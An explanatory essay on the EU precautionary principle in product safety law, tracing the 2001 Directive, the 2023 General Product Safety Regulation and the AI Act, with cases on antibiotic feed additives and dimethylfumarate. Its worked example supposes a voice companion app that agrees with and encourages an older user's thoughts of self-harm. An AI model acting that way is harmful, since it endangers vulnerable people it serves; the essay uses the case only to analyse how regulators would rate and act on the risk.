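# The precautionary principle in EU product safety law and the regulation of AI products

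## The 2001 Directive: how precaution entered EU product safety law

The precautionary principle holds that authorities may act against a possible serious harm before science has settled whether, or how often, it occurs. In European Union law, it started in environmental policy and spread to food, health and consumer goods. National authorities that police consumer products must now take it into account. Their remit includes many products that contain artificial intelligence, and it operates alongside the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. The duty to consider precaution entered product safety law with *Directive 2001/95/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) ("the 2001 Directive"). A directive sets a result that member states must achieve and leaves them to write the national rules.

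### The duty to sell only safe products

The core of the 2001 Directive is the general safety requirement in Article 3, under which producers must place only safe products on the market. It covers products meant for consumers and products consumers will foreseeably end up using, whether new or second-hand, sold or given away. A safe product is one that, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, presents no risk or only minimal risks acceptable under a high level of consumer protection. Whether a product is safe depends on the product itself, its warnings and instructions, the other products people are likely to use with it, and the people most at risk, particularly children and the elderly. Any product that doesn't meet the definition counts as dangerous, but the existence of a safer alternative does not by itself make a product dangerous.

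Legislators wrote such a broad duty because they cannot pass a law for every product that exists or might exist. Some products, such as toys and machinery, fall under EU harmonisation legislation, which sets common requirements for marketing them. Where such a law addresses a particular risk, that law applies, and the general safety requirement covers all other risks.

Under the 2001 Directive, a producer decides that its product is safe, sells it without prior approval, and is accountable for that decision afterwards. For medicines, pesticides and food additives, the company must first show scientifically that the substance is safe and obtain an authority's permission to sell it. Harmonisation legislation often falls between the two by requiring a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an independent body checks before sale that the product meets its legal requirements. The 2001 Directive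 does not require this assessment either.

Technical standards help authorities decide whether a product is safe. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sets the safety requirements for a type of product and asks the European standardisation bodies to write a standard that satisfies them. It then publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. Under the presumption of conformity, authorities treat a product that meets the national version as safe with respect to the risks the standard covers. They can still take the product off the market if there is evidence that it is dangerous. Where no harmonised standard exists, authorities look at other standards, industry codes, the state of the art and what consumers can reasonably expect.

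The checking falls to market surveillance authorities, national bodies that each member state must set up and equip with powers.

### From 1992 to 2001

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 92/59/EEC of 29 June 1992 on general product safety* (1992) had already introduced the general safety requirement, with almost the same definition of a safe product but no reference to the precautionary principle. The 2001 Directive mostly changed how much an authority could do while it was still in doubt about a product's safety.

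Under the 1992 Directive, an authority could halt sales during its checks only if it had "precise and consistent indications" that the product was dangerous. Under the 2001 Directive, it was enough that the product could be dangerous. The new law also let authorities recall products from consumers' homes, when previously they could only withdraw them from the market. Emergency measures for the whole EU had required a "serious and immediate risk" and a request from at least one member state. The 2001 Directive dropped both conditions and defined serious risk to include risks whose effects are not immediate. Its first recital, one of the numbered statements of reasons that open an EU law, lists precaution among the reasons for replacing the 1992 Directive.

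The European Commission's original draft, *Proposal for a directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (June 2000), did not mention the precautionary principle in its recitals or in its article on authorities' powers, and it kept the phrase about precise and consistent indications. This is a little odd, since the Commission had published general guidance on the principle only four months earlier. The precaution wording was added and the phrase about indications removed before the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted the final text in December 2001.

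### Article 8: the ladder of measures

Article 8 of the 2001 Directive lists the measures that market surveillance authorities may take. These become stricter as the finding about the product becomes more serious.

| Finding about the product | What the authority may do |
|---|---|
| None needed | Check its safety, demand information, take samples for testing |
| It could pose risks in certain conditions | Require warnings on it, or set conditions for its sale |
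| It could pose risks for certain people | Order a warning to those people |
| It could be dangerous | Ban its supply for as long as the safety checks take |
| It is dangerous | Ban its marketing |
| It is dangerous and already on the market | Order its withdrawal and alert consumers; as a last resort, order a recall |

Article 8(2) governs how authorities use these powers, above all the bans, withdrawals and recalls. They must act in proportion to the seriousness of the risk and take "due account of the precautionary principle". They must also encourage companies to act voluntarily, and order a withdrawal or recall only if the companies' own efforts fall short. If the risk is serious, they must act quickly and notify the Commission through a rapid alert system, then called RAPEX and now Safety Gate, which passes the warning to the other member states.

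The precaution clause guides authorities at the moment they act. It places no separate duty on makers. A maker has to sell safe products, keep itself informed of the risks its products might pose and report dangerous ones, and none of those duties refers to precaution. The clause still matters to a maker indirectly, because it can lose sales before anyone has shown that its product hurts people. (The 2023 Regulation, which replaced the 2001 Directive, has a wider precaution clause.)

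The clause's effect probably varies from one measure to another. The temporary ban is precautionary on its face, since it requires only that a product could be dangerous. The heavier measures require that the product is dangerous, and the principle plausibly affects how much proof an authority needs to conclude that it is. Article 8 does not settle this point, and the 2001 Directive's list of definitions does not include the principle.

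### What the principle demands

The EU's founding treaty does not define the precautionary principle and prescribes it only for environmental policy. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (February 2000) gives the fullest official account. This guidance is not binding, but it sets out a sequence of steps for applying the principle.

First, someone identifies a potentially harmful effect. Scientists then evaluate, as completely as they can, the hazard, how the effect depends on the dose, how many people are exposed, and the resulting probability and severity of harm. The principle becomes relevant when this work gives reasonable grounds for concern but the data are too limited to determine the risk with sufficient certainty. The Commission describes the decision whether to act at that point as "eminently political", since it is about how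 much risk a society will accept. Permitted responses include doing nothing and funding more research.

If the authorities do act, ordinary rules of risk management apply. Measures must be proportional to the level of protection the authorities have chosen, and must not aim at zero risk. They should match what authorities already do in comparable areas where the science is complete. The authorities must compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting, although health outweighs economic interests. Measures remain open to review, and the timing depends more on scientific progress than on a fixed date. A restriction lasts while the data remain inconclusive and the risk still looks too high. An authority may shift the burden of proof onto the producer in a particular case, but the Commission rejected this as a general rule. In the Commission's view, legislators had already reversed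 the burden for products that need prior approval, such as medicines.

The EU courts took up these ideas in a dispute about animal feed. In December 1998 the Council banned four antibiotics, including virginiamycin, that farmers gave livestock in low doses to make them grow faster. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people, so that related drugs would stop working in hospitals, though nobody had proved the link. Denmark had already banned virginiamycin, and the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that the Danish data did not justify the ban. The committee thought a full risk assessment had to wait for quantitative evidence of how much resistance transfers. The Council banned virginiamycin anyway, and Pfizer, the world's only producer of the drug, sued.

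The Court of First Instance ruled against Pfizer in September 2002 (case T-13/99), after the 2001 Directive was adopted but before it replaced the 1992 one in January 2004. Segnana (2002) explained in *The Precautionary Principle* that the court did not require conclusive evidence that the risk was real, but ruled out measures based on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". Authorities must first obtain a scientific assessment that is as thorough as the circumstances allow and draws on independent experts. Politicians may depart from the experts' advice if they give reasons at least as scientifically rigorous as the opinion they reject. A risk implies some probability of harm, and authorities cannot set the acceptable level of risk at zero, according to the court's press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds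 ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

The ban met these conditions, partly because antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible and partly because several studies pointed to a link. The court looked only for manifest errors and declined to choose between the rival scientific views. Segnana thought this was right, since scientists have no democratic mandate to decide which risks a society should bear.

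### The sofas and shoes of 2009

Pfizer concerned EU institutions and feed additives, while the dimethylfumarate case shows how the 2001 Directive worked in practice for consumer goods. Manufacturers put small pouches of dimethylfumarate, a chemical that keeps mould off leather, inside sofas and shoe boxes to protect the goods in humid storage and transport. The chemical evaporated, soaked into the product and then passed through people's clothes onto their skin. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 March 2009* (2009), or Decision 2009/251/EC, lists painful dermatitis that was hard to treat, burns and, in some cases, acute breathing trouble in France, Poland, Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom. A press release from the European Commission (2009) reported that hundreds of people were affected and mentioned one soft toy for small children.

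No manufacturer in the EU could legally treat goods with the chemical, because nobody had authorised it there as a biocide, but the law did not stop imports of treated goods. A restriction under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, would have taken too long. Over the winter of 2008–09, France banned the chemical in seats and shoes, Spain in anything that touches the skin, and Belgium in all products. These differences mattered because Article 13 of the 2001 Directive allowed the Commission to order EU-wide measures against a serious risk only if member states differed significantly in their approach, no more specific law could deal with the problem in time, and only EU-level action could remove the risk effectively.

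By March 2009 clinical tests had identified the cause, but the safe dose was much less clear. In patch tests, where researchers apply a substance to volunteers' skin, the most severe case was a strong reaction at 1 milligram per kilogram. The Commission set the limit at a tenth of that, 0.1 mg/kg, which it considered "sufficiently below" the level that had caused the reaction. It gave no calculation for the factor of ten. The ban also covered any product that declared the chemical, for instance on a pouch, whatever the concentration.

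France issued its decree on 4 December 2008. The EU decision followed 103 days later, and the ban and recall took effect 45 days after that, on 1 May 2009. Article 13 gives governments less than 20 days by default to carry out such a decision, so this transition was fairly generous. The Commission justified it by the need for proportionality. The decision bound governments, which then had to act against sellers. In Britain, for example, the Department for Business, Innovation & Skills (2012) directed local authorities to issue withdrawal and recall notices.

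Emergency decisions of this kind lapse after a year at most, and the Commission renewed this one in 2010, 2011 and 2012. France proposed a permanent restriction in April 2010, according to the European Chemicals Agency's *Public consultation on SEAC's draft opinion on restricting the use of dimethylfumarate* (2011). Two of the agency's expert committees backed the proposal in 2011. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 412/2012* (2012) made the restriction permanent in May of that year, more than three years after the emergency decision, and kept the limit at 0.1 mg/kg.

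The Commission based its 2009 decision on the existence of a serious risk and on proportionality, without invoking the precautionary principle. This is understandable, as people had already been hurt and the cause was known. Even the tenfold margin may not count as precaution as the Commission uses the term. In its 2000 guidance, the Commission treats safety factors as part of the prudence that scientists build into a risk assessment, and warns against confusing this with the precautionary principle, which applies to the political decision that follows. The case is good evidence that authorities could act on incomplete data and revisit the result, but weaker evidence that they would act before anyone got hurt.

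### Is the principle too vague to use?

Officials who must take "due account" of an undefined principle have little guidance, and critics have long made this complaint about precaution in general. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union*, cite a count of 19 versions of the principle. They also examined 15 EU laws, regulatory decisions and judgments, and rated how strongly each applied it. In a strong application, the authority can act on slight evidence of harm and the maker often has to prove safety, while in a weak one the authority needs firm evidence. Eight of the 15 were laws, of which they rated three strong, three moderate and two weak, and they found very little consistency in what triggered precaution. All eight laws came after the Commission's guidance, which was meant to prevent such inconsistency. The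 sample is small, though, and they chose it for variety. It does not include the 2001 Directive.

The Commission had already answered this objection, arguing that proportionality is also a general notion and that decision-makers and courts give such notions their content over time. The other seven cases in the review lend this some support. Garnett and Parsons found the decisions and judgments more consistent than the legislation, and most required solid evidence. The Court of Justice rejected a Danish ban in a case about fruit juice and a Dutch one in a case about breakfast cereal because the governments lacked data showing a real threat to health. It upheld the EU's ban on British beef during the mad cow crisis on weaker causal evidence, but the possible harm was far graver. These cases suggest, as a usable rule of thumb, that an authority needs less proof when the possible harm is worse.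 Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* also treats the principle as a limit on the EU institutions' discretion.

The reply seems right about procedure, since an authority that has to produce an assessment and explain its departures from expert advice cannot ban things on suspicion alone. But the conditions do not specify how probable a harm must be, or how strong the evidence for it. In Pfizer the scientific committee and the Council looked at much the same material and came to opposite conclusions, and a court that checks only for manifest error might well have upheld a refusal to ban too. National officials applying Article 8(2) must also decide how much probability and evidence is enough, often without a standing scientific committee to consult.

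## The 2023 Regulation: a general precaution clause and products that learn

The Commission first tried to replace the 2001 Directive in 2013, but the member states could not agree, and it withdrew the plan in 2020. By then the Directive was out of date. *General product safety regulation* (Evroux, 2023), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that shopping had moved online and that 26% of the alerts national authorities sent in 2020 concerned products sold online. Few consumers returned recalled goods. The Commission's impact assessment found it unclear whether the Directive applied to AI, software updates or software sold on its own. A supporting study also raised the problem that a product with machine learning, unlike sofas or shoes, can be safe when sold and become riskier later.

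The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) ("the 2023 Regulation"), which the Commission proposed in June 2021, has applied since 13 December 2024. A regulation binds people and companies directly, so governments no longer write their own versions. The general safety requirement is now in Article 5 and covers importers and distributors as well as manufacturers. The Commission can also order EU-wide measures against a serious risk without first showing that member states disagree about it, which it had to show in the case of dimethylfumarate.

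The 2023 Regulation drops the graduated list of measures in Article 8 of the 2001 Directive. National authorities now get their powers from a separate 2019 law on market surveillance. The Regulation also replaces the old precaution clause, which required authorities to consider the principle when they took measures, with a broader one.

### Whom the precaution clause binds

Article 2(5) reads: "This Regulation shall be implemented taking due account of the precautionary principle." It doesn't specify who must do this. The clause is among the general provisions and applies to the whole Regulation, including the chapter on manufacturers' obligations to their customers. It might therefore require companies to apply the principle to their own products, or it might still bind only the authorities.

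The European Commission takes the first view. Its presentation for businesses, *EU General Product Safety Regulation* (2025), lists the application of the principle "by all actors" among the main novelties. Its *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) go further and tell manufacturers to take the principle into account when they analyse risks, write their technical documentation, correct a dangerous product or report one.

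The drafting history, however, suggests that the clause is directed at authorities rather than companies. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) used "applied" in the clause where the final text uses "implemented", and it included a recital calling for precaution "by all relevant actors". The adopted text dropped that recital. "Implemented" fits authorities better than companies, and the Regulation's chapter on the work of authorities is titled "Market surveillance and implementation".

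Some members of the European Parliament wanted a weaker principle. Parltrack's *77 Amendments of Adam BIELAN related to 2021/0170(COD)* records a proposal to replace the principle in the recital with a "risk-based approach" focused on "realistic hazards". Niang's *MEPs' compromise effort on proposed EU General Product Safety Regulation* reports that Dita Charanzová, who steered the law through Parliament, wanted to keep precaution but link it to a risk-based approach. Neither position explains why the verb changed, and legislators may have thought the recital merely repeated the article.

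The 2025 guidelines also stretch the precautionary principle to cover product design. The Commission's 2000 guidance treated precaution as a political decision, which a company does not make when it designs a product. Under the 2025 guidelines, businesses should foresee dangers as far as possible. This is good engineering, but it was already part of the duty to sell safe products.

The wording slightly favours the narrower reading, though the practical difference is probably small. It would be hard to fine a company for breaching Article 2(5) alone, since the clause prescribes no particular conduct. But an authority can apply the precautionary principle when deciding whether a company's risk analysis was good enough. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Noerr expects enforcement authorities to use them to help interpret the Regulation (*New Commission guidelines on the GPSR*,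 2025).

### The safety test for a product that learns

The 2023 Regulation leaves the 2001 Directive's definition of a safe product almost unchanged but adds a definition of risk, which the Directive lacked. It defines risk as the combination of the probability that a hazard causes harm and the severity of that harm. This makes assessments more orderly, but it also requires assessors to estimate the probability of harms that have not yet been counted.

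Article 6(1) lists what an assessor must consider, and three of its items matter most for AI.

Point (c) covers the effect of other products on the one being assessed, including "non-embedded items" that determine, change or complete the way it works. For example, a talking toy may contain only a microphone and a loudspeaker and get its answers from a language model on a remote server. The assessor has to assess the toy with the model connected.

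Point (g) covers cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety. It also covers loss of connection, so the assessor has to consider what a fall detector does when the network fails.

Point (h) reads in full "the evolving, learning and predictive functionalities of the product". Both (g) and (h) apply only where the nature of the product requires it. Article 6 does not explain how to assess a function that will change after the assessment. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, reads the guidelines as requiring continuous assessment even of low-risk products that use AI. That seems a fair inference, since the definition of a safe product covers the actual duration of use, and manufacturers must keep their technical documentation up to date.

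Under the 2023 Regulation, harm can be mental as well as physical. The recitals cite the World Health Organization's definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. They call for assessments of digitally connected products to include "the risk to mental health", especially for vulnerable consumers such as children. The 2021 proposal specifically named depression, loss of sleep and altered brain function. Under the Commission's guidelines, which restore part of that list, a product's design and foreseeable use should not endanger cognitive abilities or cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep. Recitals and guidelines only help to interpret the law, and the articles themselves refer simply to "health and safety", but it would be hard to argue that a product that drives people to despair is safe.

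### The manufacturer's duties before and after sale

Under Article 9, a manufacturer must carry out an internal risk analysis before it sells a product and record the results in technical documentation, which it must keep for ten years. The level of detail depends on the product's complexity and the risks the manufacturer has found. No outside body checks the analysis before sale. After the sale, the manufacturer must investigate complaints and accidents. If it has reason to believe the product is dangerous, it must act at once, recalling the product if necessary, and inform consumers and authorities.

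The 2023 Regulation leaves a gap for products already covered by harmonisation legislation. Article 2(1) exempts these products from the whole section containing the manufacturer's risk analysis and the rule on modified products. The general safety requirement still covers any risk that the harmonisation legislation does not, and the Commission gives the self-learning capabilities of low-voltage devices as a possible example. A speaker with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so its manufacturer analyses risks under the Radio Equipment Directive. If that directive does not cover the risk that the speaker's spoken responses could persuade its owner to do something harmful, the manufacturer must still sell a safe speaker, but the 2023 Regulation does not require a documented analysis of that risk.

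Article 13 deals with changes to a product, whether physical or digital. A change is substantial if it affects safety and meets three conditions:

- the initial risk assessment did not foresee it;
- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or raises the level of risk;
- the consumer did not make it, or have it made, for personal use.

Anyone other than the manufacturer who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified part, or for the whole product if the change affects the safety of the whole. This rule is easy to apply to a workshop that fits motors to bicycles, but with AI products it is less clear who has made the change. Many companies build products on a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many tasks and which another firm supplies and updates. If an update makes a companion app more likely to give dangerous advice, the model's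 supplier might count as a manufacturer of the app. If the app changes because it learns from its users, there may be no separate person to hold responsible, and the duties stay with the original manufacturer. According to a recital, updates that substantially modify a product and affect its safety should lead to a new risk assessment, but Article 13 covers only changes made by someone other than the manufacturer.

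Article 20 adds a duty for manufacturers to report accidents without undue delay to the authorities of the country concerned, through an online portal called the Safety Business Gateway. Noerr notes that the guidelines settle a doubt about the German text, and that only death or serious harm to health triggers the duty. The required causal link is harder to determine, because paragraph 1 refers to an accident "caused by" a product, while paragraph 2 refers to occurrences "associated with" its use. When someone takes their own life after months of conversation with a chatbot, the association is clear, but causation may never be established. A company that waits for proof of causation might never file a report, and authorities would lose the data they need to spot a pattern. The precautionary principle supports the broader reading, and a recital reduces the legal risk of reporting by stating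 that a notification is not an admission of liability.

### Where precaution stops

Articles 6(2) and 8 limit how far an authority can go. Article 6(2) keeps the rule on safer alternatives, so an authority cannot treat a chatbot as dangerous just because a competitor's handles a mental health crisis better. It has to show that the chatbot's own risk is unacceptable. The competitor's safeguards can still matter indirectly. Where no published standard or national rule covers a risk, the assessment under Article 8 takes into account the state of the art and what consumers can reasonably expect, and both tend to rise as the better products improve.

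The other limit is the presumption of conformity, which Article 7 keeps for products that meet a published European standard. Where there is no such standard, compliance with national health and safety rules has the same effect. To act against a product that has this presumption, authorities need "evidence" under Article 7(3) that it is dangerous, so general doubt is not enough. For now, the presumption protects few AI products from precautionary action. The Commission's examples of products with relevant standards include childcare articles, lighters, bicycles and gym equipment, and a toy that meets a standard on sharp edges is not presumed safe in what it says to a child. If standards for conversational products are published, makers who meet them will be considerably better protected from action based on thin evidence.

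### Is a chatbot a product?

These rules apply only to a "product", which Article 3 defines as "any item, whether or not it is interconnected to other items", that a business supplies to consumers or that consumers are likely to use. A robot vacuum cleaner and the software inside it plainly qualify, but a downloaded app or a chatbot on a website may not.

The Commission's guidelines extend the definition to intangible items and expressly include apps and chatbots. The preparatory work supports this reading. Evroux reports that the impact assessment compared a limited revision that excluded software with a full one that included it, and that the Commission preferred the full one. Parliament had asked in 2020 for definitions that clearly covered stand-alone software. Article 6(1)(c) also supports this reading, because a non-embedded item that changes how another product works could easily be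 an app.

There are also reasons to think the 2023 Regulation may not cover pure software. It uses the word "software" elsewhere, for instance in its definition of an online interface, but not in its definition of a product. The recitals on refunds and recalls discuss the DVD or memory card that carries digital content, which suggests that the drafters were picturing physical objects. The Regulation also excludes services, and a chatbot that runs on the provider's computers for a monthly fee looks rather like a service. Taylor Wessing calls the Commission's inclusion of pure software questionable in view of the legislative process. Niang reports that opponents in the committee debate argued that including software would make the law disproportionate and leave unclear which standards and which supervisory authority applied.

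The technology industry made a similar case. The Disruptive Competition Project's *No, standalone software isn't a "product"* (2022) argued that an app is very unlikely to injure anyone, and that rules on packaging and batch numbers make no sense for code. The point about batch numbers is fair, although Article 9 accepts any "other element" that identifies the product, and a version number would presumably qualify. The claim about injury is weak once harm to mental health is counted. The article also said that including software went far beyond the Commission's proposal, which is hard to reconcile with the option the Commission chose.

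The Commission's reading seems better, mainly because "any item" is so broad and the drafters set out to remove the uncertainty. But they could have done so with one word, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

The Product Liability Directive of 2024, which governs compensation for people harmed by defective products, expressly includes software in its definition of a product. During the negotiations, a European Parliament committee wanted a recital to add "irrespective of the mode of supply". Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Application of the General Product Safety Regulation to Software* points out that the directive also covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, so software developers will face claims for psychological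 as well as physical injury.

Liability law requires damage and a defect, so precaution plays no role in it. But it makes it more important whether software counts as a product under the 2023 Regulation. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage. If a chatbot is a product under the 2023 Regulation, a breach of the general safety requirement could therefore help an injured user win compensation. Otherwise, the user has to find another such requirement that was broken to rely on the presumption.

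### A worked example: the voice companion

Suppose a company sells a voice companion app that chats with older adults who live alone, remembers earlier conversations and adapts to its user. A daughter complains that when her father said he wanted to hurt himself, the app agreed with him. He is unharmed, and there are no reports of injuries. Assume that the app is a product and that no other EU law covers this risk.

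To rate the risk, an authority can use the method in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019), which contains the guidelines for the EU alert system and to which the 2023 Regulation still refers. The assessor describes the steps by which the product could hurt someone, estimates the probability of each, and multiplies them to get the probability of harm over the product's foreseeable life. The assessor then combines this probability with one of four levels of severity. Level 3 covers injuries that normally need hospital treatment and affect a person for more than six months or permanently. Level 4 covers death and severe disability.

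| Probability of harm over the product's life | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | High | Serious |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Medium | High |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Low | Medium |
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low |

The chain here has three steps. A user tells the companion about thoughts of self-harm, the companion encourages those thoughts, and the user dies as a result. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 user in 20 discloses such thoughts and that 1 in 50 of those the companion encourages dies as a result. These two probabilities multiply to 1 in 1,000, so the rating depends on how often the companion encourages users who disclose such thoughts. If it encourages 1 in 5 of them, the overall probability is 1 in 5,000 and the risk is serious. If it encourages 1 in 50, the risk is high; at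 1 in 500 it is medium, and at 1 in 5,000 it is low. Without information about this middle step, a product that might kill someone could be rated anywhere from low to serious in the severity 4 column.

Testing narrows the range slowly. If the company simulates 100 users in crisis and the companion behaves well every time, the true failure rate could still be about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the overall probability would be roughly 1 in 33,000, which is a high risk. To show with the same confidence that the risk is low, the company would need to simulate about 3,000 users without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for the version it tested, and only if the simulated users behaved like real ones.

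Suppose the authority runs 40 tests of its own and the companion encourages self-harm in two. The best estimate of the failure rate is 5%, which makes the risk high, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%, which covers ratings from medium to serious. The other two steps are also guesses, and a tenfold error in either would move the rating by a whole band.

The authority has seen the failure happen, so the risk is more than hypothetical, and it has assessed the danger as far as the data allow. The calculation does not determine which end of the range to act on. The precautionary principle permits the authority to give weight to the upper end, because the possible harm is death and the users are vulnerable. If it treats the risk as serious and takes measures, it must alert the other member states within four working days. If it formally decides that the product is dangerous,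 authorities elsewhere in the EU must presume the same, so one country's choice within the range affects the whole market.

The authority's order must still be proportionate. It might require the company to pass any conversation about self-harm to a human helpline while testing continues, and ban sales only if the company refuses or the fix fails. The authority should review the measure as test results come in and whenever the company replaces the underlying model.

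## The AI Act of 2024: what it took from product safety law and what it left to it

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two months before it proposed the 2023 Regulation, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024. The Act applies to AI systems whether or not consumers use them, so it covers software for hiring or border control as well as toys. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) describes the Act's core as product safety law, to which legislators later added rules on general-purpose AI models and various one-off provisions.

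The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as exploiting people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Some other systems, including chatbots, must let people know they are dealing with a machine. The rest have no mandatory requirements. The European Commission presents this as four levels of risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) counts only three, because legal scholars have argued that the transparency duties don't mark a separate level.

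### Two routes to high-risk status

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Article 6(1), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, sets two conditions. The system must be either a product covered by the harmonisation legislation in the Act's Annex I or a safety component of one. That legislation must also require an independent body to assess the product before sale. AI that guides a surgical robot would normally qualify. A chatbot in a Wi-Fi speaker would not, because it performs no safety function and the speaker's maker can usually do the assessment itself. The Act therefore relies on older decisions about which products are dangerous enough to need an outside check.

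The other route depends on what the system is for. Annex III lists uses, such as sorting job applications, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. The Commission can add uses that pose at least as much risk as those already listed.

A provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, can opt a system out of Annex III under Article 6(3) if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk. This may be because the system only does a narrow procedural task, for example. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this invites "risk hacking", where companies choose methods of measurement that put their systems in a lower category. They found no method for calculating risk in the Act's impact assessment or in the Commission's later guidelines. An authority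 can overrule a provider's classification, but it has nothing comparable to the table of probabilities and severities used to rate consumer products.

### The borrowed tools

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must set up risk management, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The provider then completes a conformity assessment, attaches the CE marking and monitors the system in use.

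The AI Act relies on conformity assessment, as EU law already does for lifts, toys and medical devices. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, trace this approach to a framework for product laws which assumes that manufacturers know their products best and should therefore assess them. They predicted that AI providers would hardly ever need an outside body. This is largely true under the adopted text. Providers assess themselves in seven of the eight Annex III areas. In the eighth, biometrics, they need an outside body only if they have not fully followed harmonised standards or no such standards exist. AI in products undergoes the assessment prescribed by the relevant product law.

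The drafters adapted some of the tools to software. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that a "recall" can mean disabling a system as well as getting it back. But the definition covers only systems supplied to "deployers", which excludes people who use AI privately. Read literally, it does not cover systems in consumers' homes, where the 2001 Directive had introduced recalls.

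The Act also deals more neatly than the 2023 Regulation with products that learn. A change requires a new conformity assessment only if the provider did not plan for it in the original one, so a provider can assess a defined range of learning in advance. This works for a system that adjusts within known limits, but less well for one that develops behaviour its provider did not foresee.

### Acting against systems already on sale

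Article 79, in the European Commission's consolidated text, applies when a market surveillance authority has "sufficient reason to consider" that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority then checks whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days, or sooner if a sectoral law requires it. If the company fails to act, the authority imposes provisional restrictions or a ban in its own country and notifies the other member states. The measure counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another authority objects within three months, or 30 days if the system breaches one of the Act's bans.

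Article 82 covers high-risk systems that meet every requirement but are still dangerous. The national authority must order the company to remove the risk, and the Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified. The corresponding rule for consumer products allows authorities to act against a product despite its presumption of conformity.

Articles 79 and 82 help little with a dangerous system that is not high-risk. The Act places few or no requirements on such a system, so an authority will rarely find the non-compliance that Article 79 requires, and Article 82 covers only high-risk systems. The voice companion, for example, could comply fully with the AI Act by disclosing that it is a machine. An authority would have to use the 2023 Regulation instead.

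Article 79 is also slower in one respect than Article 8 of the 2001 Directive, which let authorities ban a product's supply while they checked it. Under Article 79, authorities impose restrictions after the check, although the general market surveillance law of 2019 lets them act faster when a risk is serious.

### Precaution without the name

The AI Act never mentions the precautionary principle in its articles or recitals. The code of practice for providers of general-purpose models, which the Commission approved in August 2025, recognises the principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, but signing the code is voluntary.

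Some of the Act's rules are still precautionary in effect. Teichmann (2025), in *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the whole scheme of risk levels as an attempt to reconcile precaution with proportionality. The best example is probably the requirements for high-risk systems. A company that sells exam-grading software has to document and control the software's risks even if nobody has shown that such software has ever harmed a student. Article 82 is another example, because it relies on the 2019 law's definition of risk, under which a product need only have the potential to cause unacceptable harm.

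The AI Act's bans are a weaker example of precaution than they look. The Commission treats precaution as a response to scientific uncertainty, but several of the bans have other grounds. Legislators would presumably object to governments scoring citizens on their social behaviour even if they knew exactly what the effects would be. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities applies only where significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely, which is a fairly ordinary standard of proof.

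The Act also accepts some risk rather than aiming at zero. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out that providers of high-risk systems may leave a "residual risk" if they judge it acceptable, and calls this "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

### Who covers which risk

Two provisions set the boundary between the laws. Article 2(9) of the AI Act leaves other EU rules on consumer protection and product safety in force. Under Article 2(1) of the 2023 Regulation, more specific laws take precedence, but only for the risks they cover. Recital 166 of the AI Act says that AI systems "related to products" should be safe even if they are not high-risk, and that the 2023 Regulation applies to them as a "safety net".

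| AI product | Duties under the AI Act | Left to the 2023 Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component of a consumer product that needs independent assessment | All high-risk requirements | Risks that no specific law covers, probably few |
| Chatbot in a Wi-Fi speaker | Transparency | Risks outside the Radio Equipment Directive |
| Voice companion app, if software is a product | Transparency | Nearly all safety risks |
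| Hiring software for employers | All high-risk requirements | Nothing |
| Scheduling software for a factory | None | Nothing |

The explicit precaution clause is in the 2023 Regulation and applies wherever that law does. Among consumer products, it therefore applies most fully to those that the AI Act regulates least. This does not hold for products that only businesses use, as the last row shows.

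This makes some sense, because the high-risk requirements deal with uncertainty before sale by forcing the provider to test and document. Where nobody has to do that, authorities are more likely to face a possible danger with little data, so a rule about acting on little data is most useful there. The drawback is that authorities also have less evidence to request. An authority investigating a high-risk system can ask for logs, test reports and details of the training data, whereas for the voice companion it can ask for the manufacturer's internal risk analysis, which may be short.

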